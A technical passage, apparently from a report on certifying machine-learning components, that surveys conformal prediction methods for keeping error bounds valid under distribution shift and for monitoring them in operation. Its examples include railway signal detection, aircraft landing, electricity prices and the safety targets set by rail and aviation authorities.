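At the same nominal severity, coverage was 84% when the brightness was changed but fell to 50% with blur. A team that has tested coverage under one kind of degradation therefore can't assume much about coverage under another.

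The sets shrank as the images got worse, whereas larger sets could have alerted the next system to the problem. On a badly degraded image, often no label scores below the threshold set on clean images, and the procedure returns an empty set. That failure is visible, but many others were not. At the highest contrast severity, 24.3% of images received at least one label and only 5.3% received the right one, so nearly four in five of the non-empty sets were wrong. A fixed margin in pixels gives even less warning, since it never changes.

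### Reweighting for a known change in inputs

If the applicant knows how the inputs will change, calibration can imitate the new conditions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration example by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more common its input will be in operation than it was at calibration:

$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

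For a new input $x$, the threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,S_i \le q} w(X_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)\Big).$$

With equal weights this is the ordinary conformal threshold. With the right weights, coverage in operation is at least $1-\alpha$.

In the fog example, the weight is $0.40/0.05 = 8$ for a foggy image and $0.60/0.95 \approx 0.63$ for a clear one. Take 1,000 calibration images, 50 of them foggy. The foggy images have a total weight of 400 and the clear ones 600. Suppose the old margin missed 24 foggy signals and 76 clear ones. Those misses now weigh

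$$24 \times 8 + 76 \times 0.63 \approx 192 + 48 = 240,$$

or 24% of the total, which is the miss rate calculated above for the new line. The margin has to grow until the misses weigh at most 99.4 if the new image is clear, or 92.8 if it is foggy. The difference is small, so the team could use the larger margin for every image, and the train would not have to recognise fog.

The result is 90% coverage on average over the new mixture. It could consist of 96% in clear weather and 81% in fog.

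Reweighting also makes the calibration set behave like a smaller one. Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard rule of thumb for its effective size:

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2} = \frac{1000^2}{50 \times 8^2 + 950 \times 0.63^2} \approx 279.$$

Coverage would therefore vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.95.

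The guarantee requires $P(y \mid x)$ to stay the same, the weights to be right, and every kind of input met in operation to have been possible at calibration. An input that was impossible at calibration has an infinite likelihood ratio. Inputs that were possible but rare can also cause problems. If only one of the 1,000 calibration images were foggy, its weight would be 400, and so would the weight of a new foggy image. The new image would then account for 400 of a total weight of 1,400, which is more than the 10% allowed, so the margin in fog would be infinite.

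Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA aerofoils, each with five input variables. They used a quarter of the data to fit a linear model and another quarter for calibration, then resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, which created a shift. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of the unshifted data and 82.2% of the shifted data. Weighting with the true likelihood ratio restored coverage to 90.8%.

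They then estimated the weights from unlabelled data by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from shifted ones. If the classifier estimated a probability $\hat p(x)$ that an input came from the shifted set, the input's weight was $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$. Average coverage was 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests. The test was favourable, since it had five variables and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even so, the random forest sometimes estimated a probability of 1, which makes the weight infinite, and they had to cap the probability at 0.99.

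An image has hundreds of thousands of variables, so a classifier could tell two cameras apart by their noise alone, and the weights estimated from it would be close to zero for almost every calibration image. Estimating the weights from a short summary of the image is more promising. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) compares weights based on a classifier's scores with weights based on its internal representation, on small images degraded by fog, blur and other corruptions. Tibshirani and colleagues also suggest using a simple variable that causes the change, if there is one, as the fog calculation does. That calculation needs only the two fog shares, but it assumes that fog on the new line looks like fog in the calibration set.

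The total variation bound limits how far coverage can fall if the forecast is wrong. If the team prepares for 40% fog and encounters 50%, the distance between the forecast and the real mixture is 0.10, and coverage is still at least 80%.

### Separate margins when only the mixture changes

The team does not need to forecast the share of fog if it has already computed a separate margin for each kind of weather. If coverage is at least 90% in both fog and clear weather, it is at least 90% in any mixture of the two.

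If the system can't identify an image's group, it can use the largest of the groups' margins for every image. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on changing mixtures of 26 groups of images. Coverage under ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target for some mixtures. Using the largest margin kept coverage far above the target for all of them, so the sets were much larger than most images required. The paper's own algorithms, which adapt to the mixture, also met the target for every mixture, with coverage closer to it.

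### Reweighting for a change in label frequencies

Label shift works in a similar way, with weights that depend on the answer. Suppose stop signals make up 20% of the calibration images and 40% of those on a new line. If the prediction sets contain the truth for 80% of stop signals and 92.5% of the others, coverage falls from 90% to 87.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, correct such losses by reweighting. The weight of a label is

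$$v(y) = \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)},$$

which here is 2 for "stop" and 0.75 for the other labels. The new image's label is unknown, so the procedure computes a threshold for each candidate. A candidate $y$ stays in the set if its score is at most the smallest $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,S_i \le q} v(Y_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n v(Y_j) + v(y)\Big).$$

The general theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues covers this case too.

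Podkopaev and Ramdas need only unlabelled data from the new conditions. One can estimate the label frequencies from the classifier's outputs and its known error rates. For example, if the classifier outputs "stop" for 90% of stop signals and 5% of other signals, and outputs "stop" 39% of the time on the new line, then the true share $s$ of stop signals satisfies $0.90s + 0.05(1-s) = 0.39$, so $s = 0.40$.

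This fails if the signals also look different. If fog on the new line reduces the share of stop signals the classifier recognises from 90% to 70%, it will answer "stop" only 31% of the time, and the same equation will give 31% as the share of stop signals when it is really 40%. The weight for "stop" would then be too small just when the classifier is missing more stop signals. As with weather, a separate threshold for each label removes the need to know the new frequencies, if there are enough calibration examples of every label.

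### Guarding against every shift up to a stated size

An applicant may expect conditions to change without knowing how. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, construct prediction sets with almost exactly the right coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. They measure the distance with an *f-divergence*,

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[f\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right] \le \rho,$$

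where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Different choices of $f$ give different measures, including total variation.

To see how much larger the sets must be, consider only whether each set contains the truth. Suppose a threshold has coverage $\beta$ at calibration and $z$ in operation. The divergence between those two hit rates can't exceed the divergence between the full distributions, so

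$$\beta f\left(\frac{z}{\beta}\right) + (1-\beta) f\left(\frac{1-z}{1-\beta}\right) \le \rho.$$

The lowest $z$ that satisfies this is the worst possible coverage in operation. The engineer raises $\beta$ until that worst case is $1-\alpha$, then calibrates at $\beta$.

For total variation, the calibration level reduces to $\beta = 1 - \alpha + \rho$. If the target $1 - \alpha$ is 90% and the permitted shift $\rho$ is 0.05, the team calibrates at 95%. For the fog shift of 0.35 it would have to calibrate at 125%, which is impossible, so the only valid set contains every possible answer. The permitted shift must be smaller than $\alpha$, so a team aiming for one miss in a thousand could protect itself only against shifts smaller than 0.001.

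Other divergences can handle larger shifts, but at a price. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common choice, is

$$0.40 \ln 8 + 0.60 \ln 0.63 \approx 0.556$$

for the change from 5% to 40% fog. Protection against every shift of that size requires calibrating at about 99.985%. A finite margin would take at least 6,700 calibration images, and it would depend on the very largest errors among them. Likelihood-ratio weighting handled the same shift with 1,000 images, because the team knew that the change was fog.

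The guarantee holds only if $\rho$ is large enough. Cauchois and colleagues consider estimating the expected future shift essential to the procedure and develop estimators for it. They tested the approach on newer versions of standard image collections. A railway could compare its past winters and summers in this way, but that wouldn't show how large an unprecedented change would be.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares ordinary conformal prediction on ImageNet-C with five methods that allow for a stated shift, using distances that measure how far examples move instead of how much their probabilities change. The ordinary method had coverage below the target under every corruption. The other five kept higher coverage, and their prediction sets were a usable size under mild to moderate corruption. They all got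 worse as severity increased. A fixed allowance for shift was eventually too small, and a larger one made the sets bigger.

### Small deliberate changes to an image

Someone could also deliberately alter an image to make the model fail. Such *adversarial* perturbations can mislead a network even when they are too small to see, so prediction sets with 90% coverage on unaltered images may have much lower coverage on altered ones. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) address this problem for image classifiers in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. They did the work within DEEL, and several of them work at SNCF or IRT Saint Exupéry.

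Their method uses networks whose output can't change faster than a known rate. A function $f$ is *L-Lipschitz* if

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. Computing the smallest valid $L$ for an existing deep network is intractable in general, and easily computed upper limits are very loose. Massena and colleagues therefore train networks with constrained layers that keep $L$ at 1. In a test on a small network, the constraints made training 10% to 20% slower. They usually add nothing to the running time afterwards.

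The nonconformity score passes the network's output for label $y$ through a sigmoid, a smooth function with values between 0 and 1:

$$s(x,y) = 1 - \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{f(x)_y - b}{T}\right).$$

The constants $b$ and $T$ are settings. This score changes at most $1/(4T)$ times as fast as the output. If an attacker changes the image by at most $\varepsilon$, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, the score of any label changes by at most $\varepsilon/(4T)$. The correction adds that amount to the threshold $\hat q$. If the true label scored at most $\hat q$ on the original image, it scores at most $\hat q + \varepsilon/(4T)$ on the altered one and stays in the set. Coverage under attack is therefore at least $1-\alpha$. If $T = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the threshold rises by 0.05.

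Earlier methods either averaged the score over many noisy copies of each image or ran a formal verification tool on the network. Massena and colleagues compared their method with CAS, an averaging method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. CAS returned all 1,000 labels for every image and took 7.9 seconds per image, so they ran it on only 500 images. Their method took 0.012 seconds per image and returned 111 labels on average, with 97.4% coverage. On CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, their method returned 1.72 labels on average at $\varepsilon = 0.03$, with 94.9% coverage.

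A set of 111 labels is a clear improvement on 1,000 but still not much help to the next stage of a system. The permitted change to the image is also tiny. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colours and values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.02 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.00005. The smallest step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004. Fog that brightened every value by 0.1 would be a perturbation of nearly 39, about 1,900 times the limit. Zouzou and colleagues cite the method in their runway study as an example of keeping guarantees valid under attacks or distribution shift, but with a limit this small it offers no protection against weather.

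Massena and colleagues also show how to keep the ordinary, smaller sets and bound how far an attack could lower their coverage. They take a second labelled set, separate from the calibration set, and count the images whose true label would stay in the prediction set even if its score rose by the maximum amount. Suppose 4,300 out of 5,000 images, or 86%, pass this test. After a correction for sampling error, with $\delta = 10^{-4}$, coverage would be at least about 83% under any attack of that size. The bound holds for all values of $\varepsilon$ at once, so the applicant need not guess the attacker's strength in advance. The second set is essential because using the calibration data both to calibrate and to compute the bound invalidates the proof. Massena and colleagues found this mistake in an influential earlier guarantee and found that the CAS paper had repeated it.

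The method has so far been applied only to classification. It also needs a specially trained network, so a company that buys a detector as a black box can't use it. Before any attack, the images must be exchangeable with the calibration images, because the extra threshold accounts only for what the attacker adds.

### Knowing enough before the first journey

Likelihood-ratio weighting requires a description of operational inputs before the system has gone into operation. A railway could get one by mounting cameras on trains that people still drive. But the team could then label a random sample of those images and calibrate on it directly, without any assumption about $P(y \mid x)$. Using estimated weights instead would save the cost of labelling the sample but add a new source of error.

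Another way to avoid labelling is to calibrate on operational images, treating the model's own answers as correct. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that this tends to improve on calibration with the original data if the classifier was accurate to begin with. A tuned version achieved better coverage on corrupted images, but with larger prediction sets. However, the method counts the model's confident mistakes as correct answers, and shift makes such mistakes more likely.

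Weighting is more valuable when the applicant can forecast a change from other records. Weather data could show that a new line has fog 40% of the time before a camera has travelled on it. The applicant could also use the forecast to set an operating limit. With the original single margin, coverage is $0.92 - 0.40f$ when a share $f$ of images is foggy, so it stays above 85% while $f$ is below 17.5%. The limit would have to specify a period, because a yearly average of 17.5% could include a whole week of fog at 52% coverage. A separate margin for fog would be easier to defend, since it doesn't depend on the forecast or the period.

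If nobody can specify a distribution shift in advance, the applicant can only state an allowance $\rho$ for it and argue that the allowance is large enough. The certifier would have to judge that argument on engineering grounds. The applicant has an incentive to choose a small $\rho$, because the prediction sets grow with it and eventually become too large to use.

None of these corrections can make up for missing examples. If a railway installs a new type of lamp, somebody has to photograph it in service, label the images and measure the detector's errors on them before a train relies on the margin.

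## Updating and monitoring the bound in operation

Corrections that engineers set before deployment are only as good as the forecast of what will change. Once the system is running, engineers can use its errors to see what has changed and adjust the margin to match, but they need the correct answers to measure those errors.

### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for these adjustments. *Adaptive conformal inference* (ACI) keeps the target error level $\alpha$ but calibrates each prediction at a working level $\alpha_t$, which it corrects after every outcome:

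$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set at step $t$ missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and the step size $\gamma$ sets how much each outcome changes the working level. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.005, which narrows the next interval slightly, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

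Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.05$, a starting level of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is $0.95/50 = 0.019$, so the average error rate is between 8.1% and 11.9%.

The proof doesn't need exchangeability, because the rule corrects itself at the extremes. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the procedure returns every possible answer and can't miss, so $\alpha_t rises again. If $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, the procedure returns an empty set and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Each miss beyond one in ten lowers $\alpha_t$ by a net 0.05, and it can drop by at most 0.15 from its starting point, so there can be at most three excess misses. The upper limit, which is the one that matters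 for safety, is thus 103 misses in 1,000, much tighter than 119.

A larger $\gamma$ reacts faster but makes the intervals fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$ in their experiments. With that value, the general bound is loose: after 1,000 steps, the average error rate can still differ from the target by up to 0.181. They predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and showed four for which a fixed error level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days varied no more than it would if misses were independent and occurred 10% of the time.

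The guarantee still holds only on average over time, so failures can cluster. Suppose 100 hits in a row in clear weather raise $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.6. The margin shrinks until it covers only 40% of the calibration errors. If fog then arrives, the detector can miss 14 times in a row before $\alpha_t$ drops below zero.

The average can also include useless predictions. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1, three consecutive misses lower it to −0.035, and the next seven sets contain every possible answer. A weekly gas forecast would then go seven weeks without a usable interval, and a signal detector would produce seven boxes the size of the image, all counted as hits.

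*Conformal prediction for time series* (2020) introduced EnbPI, the ensemble method used in the gas study. EnbPI updates the list of errors instead of the error level. According to *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), its coverage is approximately right with enough data if the distribution of errors stays the same, the dependence between errors fades quickly enough, and the underlying model becomes accurate as the data grow. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) calls such conditions strong. EnbPI also draws all its errors from one pool, so it can't give wider margins to harder inputs, as Mendil and colleagues found with Air Liquide's irregular customers.

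### When the true answer arrives late

Both methods need the true answer soon after each prediction. A gas-demand forecaster gets it within about a week, when the company knows how much gas its customers used. A landing aircraft usually doesn't get it, because to check whether a predicted box contained the whole runway, someone has to draw the true box on the image or calculate it from a precise, independent record of the aircraft's position. An aircraft that had such a precise position during the approach would have less need for the camera.

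A short delay is manageable. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends a related method to labels that arrive up to $D$ rounds late, and the terms in its guarantee that depend on the step size become $D$ times larger. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that a delay that outlasts the period is equivalent to having no feedback. This applies to a landing approach that lasts a few minutes if the labels arrive a week later, though those labels could still improve the margin for later flights.

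A railway could label only some of its images. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) includes a version of ACI for labels that arrive only intermittently. But if annotators label one image in a hundred, the railway needs 100,000 images for 1,000 updates.

### French electricity prices in 2020 and 2021

Electricity prices suit these methods well because the actual prices become known every day. At noon the European market sets France's 24 hourly prices for the next day. Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024) tested interval forecasts of these prices in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*. Their team included researchers from the electricity company EDF and the research institute Inria. They trained five kinds of model on data from 2016 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020 and 2021, a period that included the start of a steep rise in prices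 and much larger fluctuations in September 2021.

Before September 2021, two of the five models, a quantile forest and an additive model, reached their target coverage without any conformal step, but none did afterwards. Dutot and colleagues then added ordinary split conformal prediction, moving the training and calibration periods forward each day, but coverage still fell short both before and after that month. One reason is that the calibration period came between the training data and the day to be predicted, so with a four-year window split in half, the model's latest training example was two years old.

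The remedy, *OSSCP-horizon*, retrains the model before each calibration day on the data immediately preceding it. Every calibration error is then a real one-day-ahead error, like the errors made in operation. Until September 2021, this method reached the target coverage with narrower intervals than the ordinary version. After that, with a linear model, it came much closer to the target than the ordinary version but still fell short.

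Adding ACI helped further. The version used, AgACI, runs ACI with several values of the step size $\gamma$ and combines the resulting intervals according to their recent performance, so nobody has to choose a single value. Coverage still fell slightly short of the target in late 2021. ACI's guarantee does not rule out such a shortfall, because the last four months of the test had only about 120 forecasts for each hour of the day. The best results came from applying AgACI to all the models and combining their intervals too. From about October 2021 the combination gave the models almost equal weight, because they were all performing badly.

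*Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) introduced AgACI and tested it on earlier French prices. On 25 January 2019 the price forecasts were far off, but most methods' intervals contained the real prices until 5 pm. EnbPI's intervals began to miss them at 11 am. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) used the same data to construct intervals only for hours that followed a low price. ACI's average coverage over all hours doesn't guarantee the right coverage for those hours.

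### Betting against exchangeability

Engineers can instead leave the margin fixed and watch for signs that it no longer applies. A single permutation test on past scores has a limited chance of a false alarm, but repeating it every day increases that chance. Independent daily tests at the 5% level would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one false alarm within 100 days.

*Conformal test martingales* avoid this problem. For each new labelled example, the monitor calculates the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high, and breaks ties at random. This share is the *conformal p-value*. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this, multiplying the capital each time by

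$$1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5), \qquad \varepsilon \in \{-1, 0, 1\}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = -1$ bets on small p-values, which come from unusually large errors. When the p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is 1, so no strategy has an expected gain. A process with this property is called a martingale. If the errors grow and 13 images in a row have a p-value of 0.05, each bet multiplies the capital by 1.45, and together they multiply it by 125.

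By a theorem of Jean Ville from 1939, the capital $S_n$ satisfies

$$P(S_n \ge c \text{ at any time}) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

With an alarm at 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, tested this on models that predict wine quality, which they trained and calibrated on white wines and then switched to reds. The gambler spread the capital over the three bets and moved some of it between them at every step. With a neural network, the median alarm came after 55 red wines when the score was the signed error and after 88 when it was the absolute error. With a support vector machine, the figures were 156 and 720, and over a quarter of the runs with the absolute error raised no alarm within 1,000 red wines. The absolute error is the natural score for a symmetric margin, but an applicant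 could monitor the signed error alongside it.

The capital also shrinks while the data remain exchangeable. In simulations of a million exchangeable observations, its median final value was $10^{-1720}$, so it would take a very long time to reach 100 after a change at that point. Vovk and colleagues therefore also compare the current capital with its earlier values. This detects late changes faster but gives a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least a chosen number of observations. When they chose a million, half of the false alarms came within about 780,000 observations.

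Neighbouring video frames are not exchangeable, so they can set off the alarm even if conditions are the same as at calibration. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches. The theorem limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect a real change.

### Looking for harmful changes only

A new colour of ballast could trigger a distribution-shift alarm without making the detector any worse. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) addresses this with a test of whether the model's error has risen by more than a tolerated amount. The tolerance is useful for conformal bounds because an unlucky calibration set can leave coverage slightly below 90% even when nothing has changed.

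A monitor detects a large rise in the miss rate sooner than a small one. Suppose it multiplies its capital by 2.4 after each miss and by 0.844 after each hit. At a miss rate of 10%, its expected capital stays level. If fog raises the rate to 24%, the capital takes about 56 labelled images to reach 100. Detecting a rise to only 12% takes about 2,200 images, even with the factors best suited to that rate.

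Some methods, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), track the average error since deployment. After a long period of good performance, a recent problem can be hard to see in this average. For example, after 10,000 images with a 10% miss rate, another 1,000 with a 24% miss rate raise the average to only 11.3%.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines monitoring with likelihood-ratio weighting. One martingale uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, a classifier begins estimating how the inputs have shifted, and the system reweights the calibration errors accordingly. A second martingale, which uses labels, tests whether the reweighted errors still fit the new data. If both detect a change, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weights to correct. If only the second does, the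 relation between inputs and answers has probably changed.

On small photographs with the mildest brightness corruption, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm but a weighted one did not. The weighted martingale did raise an alarm at the highest severity, when only 30% of the images were clean. In tests on three tabular datasets, it detected harmful changes after 116 to 190 observations on average, while a method that tracked the error rate took 537 to 803. Both methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, although for the weighted martingale this assumes the estimated weights are correct.

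The first four versions of the paper also omitted a necessary condition from the main theorem. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and given a counterexample to the original statement. Their experiments satisfy the condition, but an assessor should check which version of the theorem an applicant relies on.

Without labels, engineers can use estimated errors instead of real ones. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) reports that this controlled false alarms even when the estimates were imperfect. This approach is riskier when a change is new to the error estimator. For example, if an existing lamp combination is given a new meaning, the images still look the same as before.

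### Rejecting unfamiliar images

An aircraft can't wait for labels, but it can check whether an image resembles the calibration images before using it. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) detectors give each input a score that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, use conformal prediction to turn these scores into p-values and to assess more cautiously how well a detector works. They work at IRT Saint Exupéry, ANITI and SNCF. For $n$ calibration images, the p-value of a new image $x$ is

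$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration images scoring at least as high as } x}{n+1}.$$

An engineer could use these p-values to decide which images to reject. With 999 calibration images, a threshold of 0.01 rejects an image when at most nine calibration images score as high or higher. On average over calibration sets, this rejects no more than 1% of familiar images. At 25 frames a second, though, a 1% rate means an average of one false alarm every four seconds.

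The rate also depends on the calibration set, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points in this example. Novello and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers, using 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images each, and found that the false-alarm rates varied as the Beta distribution predicts. They therefore recommend a correction that, with probability $1-\delta$, keeps the estimated false-alarm rate at or above the true rate at all thresholds simultaneously.

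Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one, and often claim an improvement based on a difference of a fraction of a percentage point. With $\delta = 0.01$, the correction lowered the AUROC of most detectors by one to two points. In one test the best detector fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. Rankings changed little because the correction affected all the detectors similarly, but an applicant who quotes the uncorrected figure may be overstating performance.

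The choice of unfamiliar images matters far more. Of the 18 detectors in the comparison, ASH came first on one test, with 94.2%, and fifteenth on another, with 74.1%. The correction covers only familiar images that the detector wrongly rejects. It does not limit how often the detector accepts unfamiliar images, which is the more dangerous mistake for a landing aid. Engineers can measure that rate only for the kinds of unfamiliar image they have thought to collect.

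### What an alarm can still protect

An alarm can limit how long people rely on a bad margin, but it can't restore coverage for predictions already made. Suppose the railway labels one image in a hundred and fog raises the miss rate from 10% to 24%. An alarm needs 56 labelled images, so the detector will have processed 5,600 images by then. About 1,340 of them will have misses, compared with 560 at the promised rate. The railway can then stop using the detector, but trains will already have run on the roughly 780 additional images with misses.

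After an alarm, the team has to calculate a new margin by recalibrating on labelled images from the new conditions, and decide which older images to keep. Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the most recent data until it detects a change, and discarding everything earlier. On an aircraft, rejecting a single unfamiliar image helps immediately only if the crew or another instrument can take over.

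### Approving a margin that changes

Monitoring leaves the margin as the certifier approved it, while adaptive conformal inference changes it after every outcome. If the approval covers one fixed configuration, the tests behind it may not apply a month later. By then, two trains with identical software but different routes would have different margins, and nobody could have tested either margin in advance.

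An applicant could instead ask the certifier to approve the update rule, with a fixed step size, starting level and labelling procedure. The certifier would then have to accept every margin the rule can produce, including margins that expand a box to fill the image. The designers of the next stage would probably want an upper limit on the margin, such as 50 pixels. But ACI's proof relies on prediction sets that can't miss once $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, so limiting the margin removes the guarantee. If the detector's errors often exceed 50 pixels, the miss rate can stay above 10% indefinitely. The labelling would also become part of the safety case, because an annotator who draws boxes too small makes misses look like hits, which shrinks the margin.

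The railway could also keep the margin fixed between planned recalibrations and submit each new value as a change to the approved system. An assessor could then test each version before trains use it. Between revisions, the railway would have to rely on monitoring and on a safe way to operate without the detector.

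## From an error rate per prediction to a system's safety target

Even if monitoring confirms that a detector with a fixed margin misses one signal in a thousand, as the applicant promised, the assessor still can't compare that figure with a safety target, because the bound is expressed in misses per image and the target in dangerous failures per hour of operation.

### Targets that depend on severity

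The worse a failure's effects would be, the lower the rate aviation authorities allow. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the limit for a minor failure condition, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, as $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. For a catastrophic condition on a large aeroplane, the limit is of the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. A new component has to fit into a system that is already very safe. The fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

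EU Regulation 402/2013 sets similar figures for electronic systems on the railways, which EPSF, the French rail safety authority, summarises in its discussion note *Artificial intelligence* (2023). If a function's failure could plausibly and directly cause a catastrophic accident, designers need not reduce the risk further once the probability of failure is at most $10^{-9}$ per hour. For a critical accident, the next level down, the figure is $10^{-7}$. An applicant may use a less strict figure after showing that it would maintain the country's existing level of safety.

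Both figures apply to a function of the system. EPSF wants the safety demonstration to cover the whole system, and asks the model's developers to give a maximum probability for each wrong output that could lead to a hazard.

### From misses per image to hazards per hour

A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If every image shows a signal and $\alpha = 10^{-3}$, the expected number of misses can be as high as

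$$36{,}000 \times 10^{-3} = 36 \text{ per hour}.$$

At the 10% error level of the railway trials, the expected number of misses per hour would be 3,600. These figures hold even if the misses come in runs, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. But runs matter a great deal for safety. If the 36 misses are scattered over the hour, the next image can correct each one a tenth of a second later. If they come in a row, they last 3.6 seconds. A train at 100 km/h travels 100 metres in that time and could pass a signal that the system never located.

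To get from misses to hazards, the applicant needs another probability:

$$\text{hazards per hour} = \text{predictions per hour} \times P(\text{miss}) \times P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{miss}).$$

With 36 misses an hour and a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour, no more than one miss in 36 billion may lead to a catastrophe. If every miss were catastrophic, $\alpha$ would have to be about $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$.

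Conformal calibration doesn't estimate $P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{miss})$, which depends on what the train does with the output. EPSF gives the example of a camera used to detect obstacles on the track. The train keeps its speed if the model detects nothing, brakes hard for a person, animal, tree or rock, and accelerates to the maximum permitted speed for smoke, to avoid stopping beside a fire. Mistaking a tree for a rock is harmless, because the train brakes for either, but mistaking a rock for smoke could cause a collision. A classifier with a 1% error rate might make only the first kind of mistake or only the second.

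A prediction set that contains the true label can also be dangerous. If the set is "rock or smoke" and there is a rock, the prediction counts as a success, yet the train has to brake for one label and accelerate for the other. The designers could calibrate on a loss that counts only dangerous confusions, but they would first have to decide how the train responds to every possible set.

Several learned stages in a row are easier to handle, because their error levels add up, as they do for the four sides of a box. If one stage locates the signal and another reads its colour, each with an error level of $10^{-3}$, the chance that at least one fails is at most $2 \times 10^{-3}$, provided the engineers calibrated the second stage on the crops the first one produces.

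### How much data a rare failure takes

EPSF asks how many tests an applicant needs for the result to be statistically significant against the safety objective. A finite conformal margin requires at least 999 calibration examples at $\alpha = 10^{-3}$ and about a billion at $10^{-9}$. These minimums guarantee only marginal coverage, which is an average over possible calibration sets. If the applicant uses the largest of $n$ independent calibration scores as the margin, coverage falls below $1-\alpha$ with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. Keeping that probability below $\delta = 10^{-6}$ at $\alpha = 10^{-3}$ requires about 13,800 examples. Using the second-largest score instead, so that one bad image can't set the margin, requires about 16,700.

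A railway could collect that much data. But for $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ and the same $\delta$, it would need 13.8 billion examples, or 44 years of continuous filming at ten images a second, even if neighbouring frames counted as independent. The labels would also have to be far more accurate than human annotators can make them. If annotators misplace one box in ten thousand, the largest calibration error almost certainly comes from an annotation mistake.

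The applicant could instead test the whole system and measure its failures per hour of operation, rather than its errors per image. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails at most once in a billion hours, the applicant must run it for about three billion hours without a failure ($\ln 20 \approx 3$). This would take a thousand trains running day and night about 340 years.

### A bound of 4 × 10⁻⁴ on braking distance

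Labels are much cheaper when the correct answer comes from a computer program. Airbus has used this to get a low proven error rate for a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. Engineers already had a physics model for the purpose, which the authorities had validated, but it was too heavy to run on board. They trained a small neural network, called a *surrogate*, to imitate it. An estimate that is too short could lead the crew to attempt a landing on a runway the aircraft will overrun, so Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, defined safety as overestimation. A surrogate $\hat f$ of the reference model $f$ is $(1-\varepsilon)$-safe if

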